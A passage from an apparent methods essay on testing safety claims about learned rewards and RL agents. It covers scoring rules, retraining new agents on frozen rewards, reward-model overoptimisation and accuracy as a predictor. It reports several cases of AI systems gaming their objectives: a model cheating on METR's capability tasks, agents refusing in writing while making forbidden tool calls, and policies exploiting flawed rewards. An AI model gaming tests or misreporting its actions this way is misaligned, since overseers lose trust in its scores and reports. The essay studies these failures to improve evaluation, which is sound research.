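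The third row is much weaker evidence. The agent's reward was an approval signal, calculated as the difference between the outputs of two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The agent had about 0.15% of the original training and failed at the task most of the time. Blocking the camera and scoring twice takes more moves than scoring once, so an agent that seldom manages the simpler task is unlikely to manage the hack.

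Heath concludes that the result is consistent with too little training, and that the main difficulty is now building learned approval that keeps enough foresight to be useful. He also asks whether the approval signal was too weak to train any coherent behaviour. That question seems more important than the zero in the table. The run shows that the software works but provides almost no evidence that learned approval prevents hacking.

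Longer training might produce a capable agent that still doesn't hack, or it might bring the hacking back. Nobody has tested this at the original training length. Most of the new results also come from single seeds, and all come from this one gridworld. Heath did not study the original work's two other test environments. His classifiers are also far simpler than the overseers a practical system would need.

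The main comparison uses ordinary RL with about 650 times as much training as learned approval. Adding an ordinary RL run of the same length, 1,536 steps, would help a lot and take little compute. If that run didn't hack either, short training would be an obvious explanation for the lack of hacking under learned approval.

A positive control should have the same environment, training budget and tests as the agent in the safety claim, but lack the safety measure. The PS2-RL drone without its safety layer comes close, but it is only one policy, and it trained with the layer on. For a language model, the control could be the same model trained with a grader that has a known loophole. If the control also behaves safely, the authors need a harder test or a longer training run before they can credit their method for the safe behavior.

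The competence check should also test the skills the agent would need to cause the harm. A warehouse robot may learn to deliver boxes in an empty aisle without ever learning to squeeze past a worker, so its success rate there is weak evidence of whether it would take that risk if it could.

### The scoring rule can change the result

Suppose authors test a robot's policy on 200 simulated episodes. The robot collides in two, and the simulator crashes in another ten. The failure rate is 1.1% (2 out of 190) if they drop the crashed episodes, 1.0% if they count them as safe, and 6.0% if they count them as unsafe. Simulators sometimes crash because a robot has driven into something at high speed, so dropping crashed episodes can hide collisions.

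In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited 50 popular repositories for training and testing AI agents. They read a fixed version of each repository's code to see what happened when an episode failed, a grader broke or an answer was unreadable. None of the 50 reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. The audit has 51 entries because one repository handles failures in two ways. Of these, 31 dropped failures without a visible count, 11 absorbed them into the score, and nine logged them somewhere else.

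They also found 37 cases in which two programs' rules gave different figures for task success, cost or timing on comparable work. They describe a separate difference that affects training. When the reward program crashes, one library gives a reward of zero, while another marks the reward as missing. Under the first rule, the agent learns to avoid whatever it was doing when the program crashed, even if that behaviour was fine.

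Masters and colleagues then took stored results from public tests and changed only the scoring rule.

| Test | What changed | Difference in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Evaluation program | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | Method of extracting the answer | 1.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rule or language-model judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (tool use) | Final database state or the tool calls made | 16.9 |
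| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Above the median or gold medal only | 20.9 |

On τ-bench, changing the grader reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-Bench, the same submissions passed 34.2% of the time when they had to beat the median and 13.3% when they had to win gold. That is the largest gap but the least surprising, since these are plainly different achievements. The τ-bench result is more worrying because a paper could report a pass under either rule simply as "success".

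Missing answers also affected the scores. Two coding systems built on the same version of GPT-4o differed by 15.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems. One system submitted no answer for 50 problems, and the other submitted no answer for four. Scoring only the submitted answers reduced the gap to 13.3 points.

In GAP, a public test of whether agents refuse harmful requests, 1,002 (20.6%) of the 4,855 responses whose text the test marked as safe also included a forbidden tool call. In 997 of those, the agent refused the request in writing while carrying out a forbidden action. A score based only on the text would count all 1,002 as safe.

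These figures show that the effect can be larger than the improvements many papers report. They can't be used to estimate its size in a typical paper, because Masters and colleagues chose cases where public records made this sort of reanalysis possible.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, met an extreme version of the problem in June when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

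| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR's standard method gives the first figure, but METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts gives a much wider interval than the other one METR reports. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the discarded attempts included data from some of the most informative tasks.

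These estimates measure capability, not safety, but the cheating is a safety result. If a paper counts cheating as ordinary failure, a model that cheats and one that honestly gives up get the same score. Papers should report the number of cheating attempts in its own column.

### The records to publish

Most of the problems above come from publishing a summary without the data behind it. Readers can't recover a 0% run from a 70% average, and they can't rescore a crashed episode that the authors deleted. The basic record should therefore be one row per test episode, with these fields:

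| Record | What readers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Seed, checkpoint and episode number | Whether one run is much worse than the others |
| Return and task success | Whether the agent was capable or merely idle |
| Total cost and largest violation | The result under a different limit, and how bad the worst case was |
| How the episode ended, including crashes, timeouts and missing answers | The result under a different rule for failures |
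| Signs of cheating or reward hacking | Whether low scores come from inability or misconduct |

The file should include the same rows for the baselines, the unconstrained agent and the positive control. For the invented warehouse paper, five policies with 200 episodes each would take only 1,000 lines, plus any for the controls.

Besides one row per test episode, the paper should also report the safety limit, the exact definition of cost, the total number of violations during training, and the cost at regular intervals during training. For language models, the published answers should include every tool call, because the final answers alone would not have shown any of the 1,002 forbidden calls in GAP.

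Masters and colleagues propose a standard package for this, called a rollout card. It contains the record of each episode, the rule used to score the records, and a list of what that rule left out. If privacy or licensing prevents authors from releasing something, they note on the card what is missing and why. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that authors can still choose a flattering measure. However, other people can then calculate a less flattering one from the same episodes.

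## Train new agents on a learned reward before calling it safe

The warehouse paper's 1,000 test episodes come from five sampler agents, and a sampler agent can behave well while its reward is badly wrong. Even publishing every episode would not show readers how a new robot trained on the finished reward would behave.

Suppose every episode in a smaller warehouse starts at the same charging point. The sampler agent soon learns a direct route to the delivery point, so nearly all the later clips show that route. The reward network wrongly outputs 0.3 per step in one dead end behind the shelves. The sampler agent no longer goes there, so neither its behaviour nor the held-out comparisons reveal the error.

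A new agent starts by moving at random and may well wander into the dead end behind the shelves. A delivery ten steps away earns 10 points, or about 9.0 after discounting at 0.99 per step. Standing in the dead end for 200 steps at 0.3 points per step earns 0.3 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 26 after discounting. A new agent that maximises this reward will therefore stand there instead of making deliveries.

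Another difference is that the sampler agent learned from a succession of rewards, each fitted to data that included that agent's recent behaviour, while the new agent must learn the whole task from scratch using only the final reward.

### How to run the test

1. Freeze the reward. Stop collecting comparisons, and save the network together with any running averages that rescale its inputs or outputs.
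2. Start a new agent with random weights and no stored experience, and copy nothing from the sampler agent. A language model can't usefully start from random weights, so restart it from the checkpoint that preceded reinforcement learning.
3. Train the new agent on the frozen reward alone, for at least as many steps as the sampler agent had. Log its learned return and, if possible, its true return, but don't use the true return to choose settings or decide when to stop.
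4. Freeze the new policy and measure it by the true reward and by cost. If nobody can compute the true reward, show people whole episodes from both agents in random order, without labels, and ask which they prefer.
5. Score the sampler agent's final policy on the same test episodes, by the true reward and by the frozen learned reward.

The sampler agent's training log can't replace the fifth step, because the scores in it come from earlier versions of the reward. In a synthetic experiment, training the same kind of new agent on the true reward also helps. If that agent fails too, the task is too hard for this kind of agent, and failure on the learned reward is no evidence against that reward.

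### Good sampler agents, bad new ones

McKinney and colleagues ran this test on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, where the true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for effort. A program that knew the true reward labelled 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips over 50 rounds. They varied how long the sampler agent trained between rounds, up to a total of 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they did ten reward-learning runs, froze the ten rewards, and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50. All the new agents used the sampler agent's algorithm (SAC) with the same hyperparameters.

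Longer training between rounds improved the sampler agents' performance but worsened that of new agents trained on the learned reward. A paper that reported only the sampler agents' results would therefore have recommended the setting that produced the least reusable rewards.

McKinney and colleagues looked for the cause in the comparisons. In a data set from an 8-million-step run, most clips showed behaviour with a high true reward, while a data set from a 1-million-step run covered poor, middling and good behaviour more evenly. They suggest that the reward network overfits to good running and then gives poor guidance to a new agent, which runs badly at first. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis. A more direct test would keep the long training, add comparisons of bad running, and check whether new agents then learn to run well.

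Their other main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a wall across the middle and a gap two cells wide in the wall. The agent earns reward by staying in the inside room. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than their sampler agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the experimenters averaged five reward networks instead, every new agent did at least as well as its sampler agent. The sampler agents themselves barely changed, so anyone who looked only at them would have missed the improvement.

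The sampler agents spent most of their time inside, so few comparisons covered the outside room, and a single network sometimes output a high reward there by accident. McKinney and colleagues call such values "reward delusions". If a delusion exceeds every genuine reward, the best policy is to go where it occurs and stay there.

Averaging helps because it shrinks the largest error, as a rough calculation shows. The outside room has about 200 cells. If a network's errors there were independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the largest would average about 2.7s. Averaging k networks with independent errors divides s by √k, so with five networks the largest error falls to about 1.2s. If the best genuine reward is 2s, a single network will usually have a delusion larger than that, but the average of five usually won't.

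But the five networks learn from overlapping data, so their errors may well be correlated. With correlation ρ between networks, the variance of the average is

s² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

At ρ = 0.5 and k = 5, the largest error is still about 2.1s, just above the genuine reward, because averaging over an ensemble doesn't remove errors that all its members share.

The ensemble result comes from 20 seeds in one gridworld. Even with no failures in 20 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%. McKinney and colleagues also repeated the training-length experiment in a simpler 10-by-10 grid. There, training the sampler agent for longer did not noticeably harm the new agents, even though a direct measure of distance showed the learned reward moving further from the true reward after 400,000 steps.

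They acknowledge that their true rewards are simple (HalfCheetah's is nearly linear in the reward network's inputs) and that they don't know whether ensembles or shorter sampler training would help in larger problems. The safest lesson to apply elsewhere is that a sampler agent's score can move in the opposite direction from new agents' scores.

An earlier test shows that such failures also occur in more complex tasks. Ibarz and colleagues learned rewards for nine Atari games from up to 6,800 labels per game, mostly from a program that had access to the game score. They froze the reward from the most successful seed in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside the reward, even though a finished reward should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse,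 and its predicted reward rose during training while its game score collapsed.

Picking the best seed makes this test lenient, so the three failures are more striking. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from the program's labels matched the true score well on the behaviour of the agent trained alongside it, but the new agent found behaviour that this comparison had not covered. Comparing rewards directly can therefore miss a failure. The published learning curves show only one seed per game, so they establish that the failure can happen but not how often.

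### Which new agents to train

The new agents in HalfCheetah differed from their sampler agents in seed and starting point but not in design, which is the least a test should vary. People who reuse a reward usually want to do something new with it, so the test should include whatever they are likely to try.

| New agent | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Same algorithm, new seeds | Whether the reward can teach a beginner |
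| Another algorithm | Whether the reward suits only one way of learning |
| Larger network | Flaws that take more skill to exploit |
| Longer training | Flaws that agents find late |
| Finer actions or better observations | Flaws that take precision or information to exploit |
| Changed environment | Whether the reward depends on accidents of the original one |

The ranking of Booth and colleagues' rewards changed with the algorithm, which is enough to justify the second row. The classic evidence for the next three rows comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and made the agents more capable in several ways.

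| Change to the agent | Task | Flawed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | Traffic | Rose | Fell, in places abruptly |
| More training steps | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Finer control of acceleration | Traffic | About the same | Fell |
| More infection testing | Pandemic policy | About the same | Fell slightly |

In one traffic task, cars from a side road must merge onto a highway. The true reward depended on average commute time, while the flawed one used average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled, but larger ones stopped those cars on the side road, so highway traffic never had to slow down. This raised average speed even though the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

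Five of the nine flawed rewards led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those the drop came suddenly at some network size. A test on small and medium networks can therefore miss a failure that appears at the next size up, so authors should state the most capable agent they tested when they make a safety claim. The other four rewards caused no drop. In a Riverraid variant that rewarded survival without shooting, larger networks usually earned more true reward too, because they flew better.

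It also helps to vary more than one factor, such as both network size and training length. Pan and colleagues list four rewards that caused no misalignment, based mainly on varying network size. One of the four seems to be the Riverraid reward in the table above, yet longer training on that reward lowered the true reward.

Their rewards were hand-written to contain flaws, so the figure of five in nine doesn't estimate how often learned rewards fail. But the flaws were not crude, since in most cases the flawed and true rewards were strongly and positively correlated, even on the behaviour of agents that had already learned to exploit the difference. Reporting a high correlation therefore can't replace training a new agent.

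A learned reward can be wrong in a changed environment and still train agents that do well there. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, fitted a reward network to a gridworld in which the agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. They altered the network's input by hand and found that it output about 1 whenever no goal block was visible. This matches the true reward in the original world, because the agent hides the only goal block by standing on it. In a new world with two goal blocks, the network's outputs were wrong almost everywhere, but agents trained on them did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

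A wrong reward can pass the retraining test. Michaud and colleagues point out that this reward would fail completely if the environment included an object that deletes the goal blocks, because the agent would head for that object. A pass supports the claim that the reward works for agents and environments like those tested, but is weaker evidence that the network has learned what the designers meant.

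With a limited budget, it makes sense to train several seeds of the sampler agent's own algorithm first, then spend the rest on the most capable agent the authors can train. Twenty small agents that all explore alike are less informative than ten such agents plus a few that might find something new.

### Language models

In language-model training, the new agent usually starts close to the data because the comparisons often come from the model's own answers. It moves away from the data later, as training changes what it writes. The problem for the HalfCheetah agents was instead that they started far from the data.

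Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of this drift in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels, then trained language models against the smaller reward models. The reward models stayed fixed, so every language model in the experiment was a downstream agent. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score being optimised kept rising.

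They described the distance a policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy's answer probabilities and the original's. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted

R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. Setting the derivative, α − β − β log d, to zero puts the peak at d\* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd\*. The formula falls back to zero at d = e·d\*, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. At only twice the peak's divergence, 92% of the gain remains. A modest amount of extra training may therefore look harmless even when the score is already past its peak, which is a reason to train new agents for much longer than the sampler agent.

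These figures depend on a fitted curve, and Gao and colleagues note that the fit probably breaks down near d = 0. The gold model is also a stand-in for people, and the experiment leaves out errors that arise when labels differ from what people want. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that earlier work also found a similar rise and fall in other methods, which train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

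*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the part of the curve where the true reward falls as the learned reward rises.

Gao and colleagues found little sign that larger policies exploit a reward sooner, though they had thought this might happen. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the two scores was similar for both policies. They compared only these two sizes and warn that a closer look could find a trend.

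Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a different pattern when they trained models to write stories. Language models acting as judges supplied the rewards by picking the better of two stories. A fixed judge with 32 billion parameters supplied the reference score. Some judges reasoned in writing before each verdict, and others answered directly. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the reference scores of the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With a judge that answered directly, larger policies scored higher.

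The two results don't directly contradict each other, because one uses KL divergence and the other uses training steps, and the training algorithms differ. Given both, results from a single policy size are a poor basis for a claim about a reward.

Raychev and colleagues also show why held-out accuracy can't replace retraining. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered directly produced policies with a higher peak Elo rating. The average gap was 126 points, which means winning about two comparisons in three on the usual Elo scale. In another experiment, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

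A serious weakness of this evidence is that the reference judge also answers directly and belongs to the same model family, so it may share the preferences of the judges that did well. When a different model from that family compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the direct judges' policies in 42, close to chance. The results also aren't averaged over training seeds. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the policy with the direct judge opened with the same line, which the reference score did not reveal. A paper that uses a judge in place of the true reward should also have people read some of the outputs.

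Refitting the reward as the policy changes can reduce overoptimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds of new labels and retraining. Restarting the policy from the base model each round was robust, while policies initialised in other ways often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, and proposes updating the reward continually from the policy's internal states. These methods may well produce better policies, but the final reward still needs to be frozen and tested on new agents before anyone can claim that it is safe to reuse.

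### Exploiting the reward or failing to learn

A new agent with a low true return may have exploited the learned reward or learned nothing. To distinguish these cases, the agent's return under the frozen reward can be compared with that of the sampler agent's final policy, with both returns computed using the new agent's training discount factor.

| New agent's learned return | True return lower than the sampler agent's | True return at least as high |
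|---|---|---|
| At least as high as the sampler agent's | The reward is wrong, since it scores a worse policy as highly as a better one | A pass for this agent |
| Lower | The agent failed to maximise the reward | No harm seen, but the agent may be undertrained |

The top left cell is the clearest and describes the three failures in Atari. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar case in language models that answer legal questions. The reward in that paper scored surface features of an answer and did not penalize refusing to commit. The models' answers became longer, included more citations, and never committed to a conclusion. The score rose without a matching gain in correctness, so training had successfully optimized the wrong objective.

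A result in the bottom left cell needs more work. The authors can train for longer or tune the agent's settings on the learned return. They can also start another agent from a copy of the sampler agent's policy and train it on the frozen reward. If the copy's learned return rises while its true return falls, the reward has a flaw that the first new agent was too weak to find. In a small gridworld, a planner can settle whether poor learning is to blame. McKinney and colleagues used one for their two-room test. Their new policies were close to the best possible under each learned reward, so poor learning could not explain the failures.

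Their HalfCheetah curves show only true return, so they don't rule out either explanation. If the hypothesis about poor guidance is right, those new agents may never have found the behaviour that the reward scores highest. The reward would still be unfit to reuse, provided that agents trained on the true reward learn the task. But the danger would be an idle robot, rather than the skilful robot doing the wrong thing that can result when agents learn well from a flawed reward.

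### Lay out the runs and the results

Several new agents trained on one reward share its flaws, so the design is nested, with agents inside rewards. Let σ_R be the standard deviation between rewards and σ_A the standard deviation between agents trained on the same reward. With m rewards and n agents on each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(σ_R²/m + σ_A²/(mn)).

Suppose σ_R is 20 percentage points, σ_A is 10, and the budget allows 50 new agents.

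| Rewards | New agents on each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 3.2 |

An author who trains 50 agents on one learned reward would see only the variation between agents and might report a standard error of 1.4. That is correct for a claim about this particular reward, but too small by a factor of 14 for a claim about the reward-learning method.

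Training one agent on each of 50 rewards gives the most precise average, but it can't show whether a failure comes from the reward or from bad luck in training the agent. It also requires 50 sets of comparisons and 50 sampler agents. The ten-by-five design that McKinney and colleagues used is a good compromise when a program supplies the labels. With human labels there may be only one reward, in which case the paper should limit its claim to that reward.

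A results table should give each reward its own row. In this invented example, each cell gives the share of episodes with a completed delivery, then the share with a collision.

| Reward | Held-out agreement | Sampler agent | New seed A | New seed B | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 95%, 0% | 93%, 0% | 94%, 1% | 96%, 0% |
| 2 | 95% | 96%, 0% | 92%, 1% | 95%, 0% | 31%, 44% |
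| 3 | 93% | 91%, 0% | 4%, 0% | 90%, 1% | 93%, 1% |
| 4 | 95% | 97%, 0% | 22%, 38% | 18%, 41% | 15%, 52% |
| 5 | 94% | 94%, 0% | 95%, 0% | 93%, 0% | 94%, 1% |

No sampler agent collides, and held-out agreement shows no sign of a problem. Reward 4 fails with every new agent, while reward 2 fails only with the larger network. The first new agent on reward 3 never collides but delivers almost nothing, so it probably failed to learn. Its learned return would help confirm this.

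Four of the 15 new agents are dangerous, but three of those four share a reward. For a claim about the method, it is better to report that two of the five rewards produced at least one dangerous agent, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 5% to 85%. The downloadable file should have one row per new agent, with its reward, algorithm, network size, training steps, learned return, true return and cost.

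### When one policy is all anyone needs

Many teams train one policy on a learned reward, test it, deploy it and then delete the reward network. They can reasonably object that a failure in another agent trained on that reward is irrelevant to their users.

The objection is right for a claim about that policy, and the money for new agents would be better spent on more test episodes. The Atari results offer some support for this way of working. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only after they froze the reward. While labels kept arriving, annotators could mark exploitative behaviour as bad once it became common, and the drops in performance were temporary. These results support a claim about training with continuing feedback, but they come from only three runs per setting.

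Safe behavior by an agent trained jointly with a learned reward doesn't show that the reward itself is safe. Joint training hides flaws in the reward by keeping the agent away from them or by correcting them when they appear, and the saved reward network has neither protection. A team relies on the reward itself when it publishes the reward, trains its next model on it, or keeps training the deployed policy after the labels have stopped. In the last case the agent is the same, but it can now leave the region where the labels kept the reward accurate.

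## Word the claim when no new agent was trained

Many papers publish a learned reward without training a new agent on it. In the invented warehouse paper, the only direct evidence about the reward is 94% agreement with held-out comparisons. If there were 200 of these comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 90% to 97%. This result supports the claim that, given two more clips from the same source, the reward will usually favour the one the labeller prefers. A claim about how an agent would behave after training on the reward needs further evidence.

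### When a small error guarantees a good policy

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) worked out how small the error in a learned reward must be to guarantee that every policy maximising that reward does well. They define the error as the average difference between the learned and true rewards, divided by the true reward's range. The average is weighted by a data distribution D, which gives the share of the data that falls on each state-action pair (a situation and the action taken in it). They measure regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

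For a given error ε and allowed regret L, a data distribution D is safe by the paper's definition if, for every learned reward with an average error of at most ε under D, every policy that is optimal under that reward has regret below L. A single exception makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

Their first result is reassuring. If D gives every state-action pair some probability, D is safe once ε is small enough. Lukas Fluri, in a summary of the paper, gives a condition that is sufficient:

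ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest probability in D) × L.

The range of returns is the gap between the expected discounted sums that the best and worst policies earn under the true reward.

Suppose a warehouse has 2,000 situations with five actions in each, so 10,000 state-action pairs, all equally likely in the data. The allowed regret is 0.1. The ratio of the two ranges can be at most 1/(1 − γ), which happens if one policy earns the highest reward at every step and another earns the lowest. The terms in γ then cancel, leaving

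ε < 0.1 / (10,000 × √2) ≈ 0.000007.

Even in the most favourable case, the average error must be below about 7 in a million. If the robot can earn its reward only once per episode and γ is 0.99, the ratio is at most 1 instead of 100, and the limit falls to about 7 in 100 million. If the data never cover some pair, the smallest probability is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The condition is strict because an average can hide one large error. Even an average error of 1 in 10,000 allows the reward to be exactly right for 9,999 pairs and wrong by its full range for the last one. If that pair is "wait in the dead end", an agent could collect the mistaken reward at every step. Fluri and colleagues show that the condition cannot be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

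Their second result concerns an error fixed in advance. If some bad policy, with regret of at least L, uses only state-action pairs that together make up less than ε of the data, then D is unsafe. This is because a learned reward could match the true reward everywhere except on those pairs, and give each of them the highest reward available anywhere. Its average error would still be below ε, because those pairs make up so little of the data. But the bad policy would earn the highest possible reward at every step, so it would be optimal under the learned reward. If 0.1% of the warehouse data cover the whole route to the dead end and the waiting there, an average error of 1% can't rule out a learned reward that makes this behavior optimal.

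Language models have many such policies, because a chatbot can give the same harmful answer in many styles. Fluri and colleagues give the example of an answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training data will look like this, so a reward that wrongly scores such answers highly would have almost no extra error on that data. If at least 1/ε bad policies have no state-action pairs in common, no data distribution is safe, because the state-action pairs of at least one policy must make up a share of ε or less. For an error of 1%, 100 such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues also prove a similar result for training with a KL penalty. It applies when every prompt has some bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

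These results describe the worst case. The definition doesn't account for how likely training is to produce the damaging reward, and Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case. It is still unknown how many real failures have this cause. A paper can therefore cite these results to show that a low error doesn't guarantee low regret, but not as evidence that a particular reward is unsafe.

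Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, provide a counterweight. Fluri and colleagues assume a policy that is optimal for the learned reward, while Shang and colleagues follow a policy that improves gradually from a given starting point. They prove that if the reward is wrong only on answers that the starting policy is very unlikely to give, then training on it for a limited time produces nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. Their limit on the total starting probability of the wrongly scored answers is

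2δ / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

where δ is the largest acceptable difference between the two policies' answer probabilities (measured by total variation distance), Δ is the largest error in the reward, B is the size of the largest feature vector and T is training time. With δ = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, the limit is about 5 in 10 million at T = 1 and 2 in 100 billion at T = 2.

The guarantee therefore weakens very quickly as training continues. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so errors on more likely answers may also be harmless, and the proof uses a much simpler policy than a neural network. Still, it suggests that authors could defend the claim "this reward is suitable for a stated amount of training from a stated starting model" more easily than "this reward is safe".

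### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Language-model researchers usually call a learned reward a reward model and rank reward models by accuracy on a benchmark of comparisons. If accuracy reliably predicted the quality of the trained policy, researchers could measure it instead of training new agents.

Two tests from 2024 were fairly encouraging. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each reward model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairings. The researchers then optimized a language model against each reward model using PPO and, separately, best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

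Kendall's rank correlation between reward model accuracy and the quality of the result was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for PPO. Ignoring ties, the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Accuracy did not predict results any better on safety prompts. Even when accuracy was also measured on safety prompts, its Spearman correlation with the PPO results was 0.53, compared with 0.61 over all prompts.

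These figures may be optimistic for real rewards. Randomly flipped labels don't bias the reward in any particular direction, but people who consistently prefer longer answers do, and the policy can exploit that bias.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge language models trained with nine public reward models. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each resulting set of preferences. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for blind comparisons of language models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. Tests that didn't require training a language model reached a correlation of 0.77 with the votes, and accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor among them. Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively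 with the votes. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original Llama model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many tests before they named the best predictor, which tends to inflate the correlation. The training method matters more for safety, because they used DPO, which trains directly on preferences, and the reward model only chose among answers that the starting model had already written. The policy therefore never searched for answers that fool the reward. The researchers had also removed unsafe prompts, so the votes measure how much users liked the models and provide almost no evidence about harm.

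In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, in which most questions have one correct answer and three wrong ones. They used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven other tests, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores. The seven tests covered skills such as mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, and none measured safety.

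Malik and colleagues then trained the model Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Low benchmark scores identified the weak ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. The match between the reward model and the policy had a larger effect. Performance dropped a lot when the two came from different lines of models, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. It also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different kind of prompt than the policy. They conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good PPO training but not sufficient.

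A paper that releases a reward model should therefore name the model it was trained from and the source of its prompts, and limit any claim to policies that share both. Malik and colleagues advise users to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading it. Each user then has a new reward model, which the original paper's tests do not cover. The PPO scores also come from the best checkpoint from training with each reward model, so they would not show a policy that improved and then collapsed.

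The results from 2026 give weaker support for accuracy as a predictor of training results. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models, three times per combination, and used another reward model as the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results. The two older benchmarks it was compared with reached 0.03 and 0.14.

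Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give the clearest example. They compared two language-model judges that reason in writing before each verdict. The judges' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. The researchers used each judge to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On other tests, one trained model's average score kept improving while the second model's collapsed. One comparison can't show how often this happens, but here a reader could not have predicted the collapse from the judges' accuracy or the rising reward.

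This is partly because accuracy treats all errors alike. Shang and colleagues describe a policy that can give an excellent answer worth 1, a decent answer worth 0.8, or bad answers worth −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the decent answer than the excellent one, it learns the decent answer first and can stay stuck on it for a very long time. A less accurate reward that wrongly scores the decent answer −1 gets the policy to the excellent answer sooner.

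Low accuracy is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, but high accuracy is only weak evidence that training on it will go well. Most of these experiments also measured general quality rather than harm, so a claim about harm needs further evidence.

### Distance from the true reward

In a synthetic experiment, authors can measure how far the learned reward is from the true one. The average difference between the two rewards' outputs can be a badly misleading measure. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 makes the difference enormous without changing which policies are better. If a reward is 0.001 for a delivery and 0 for everything else, changing 0.001 to −0.001 produces a tiny average difference, but the best policy is now to avoid deliveries. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* uses the same two problems to argue that a useful distance must be small only when two rewards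 are alike in a way that matters for behaviour.

EPIC and STARC are two distances designed for this purpose. Both ignore changes that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as multiplying every reward by a positive constant. They also ignore a particular kind of reward shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

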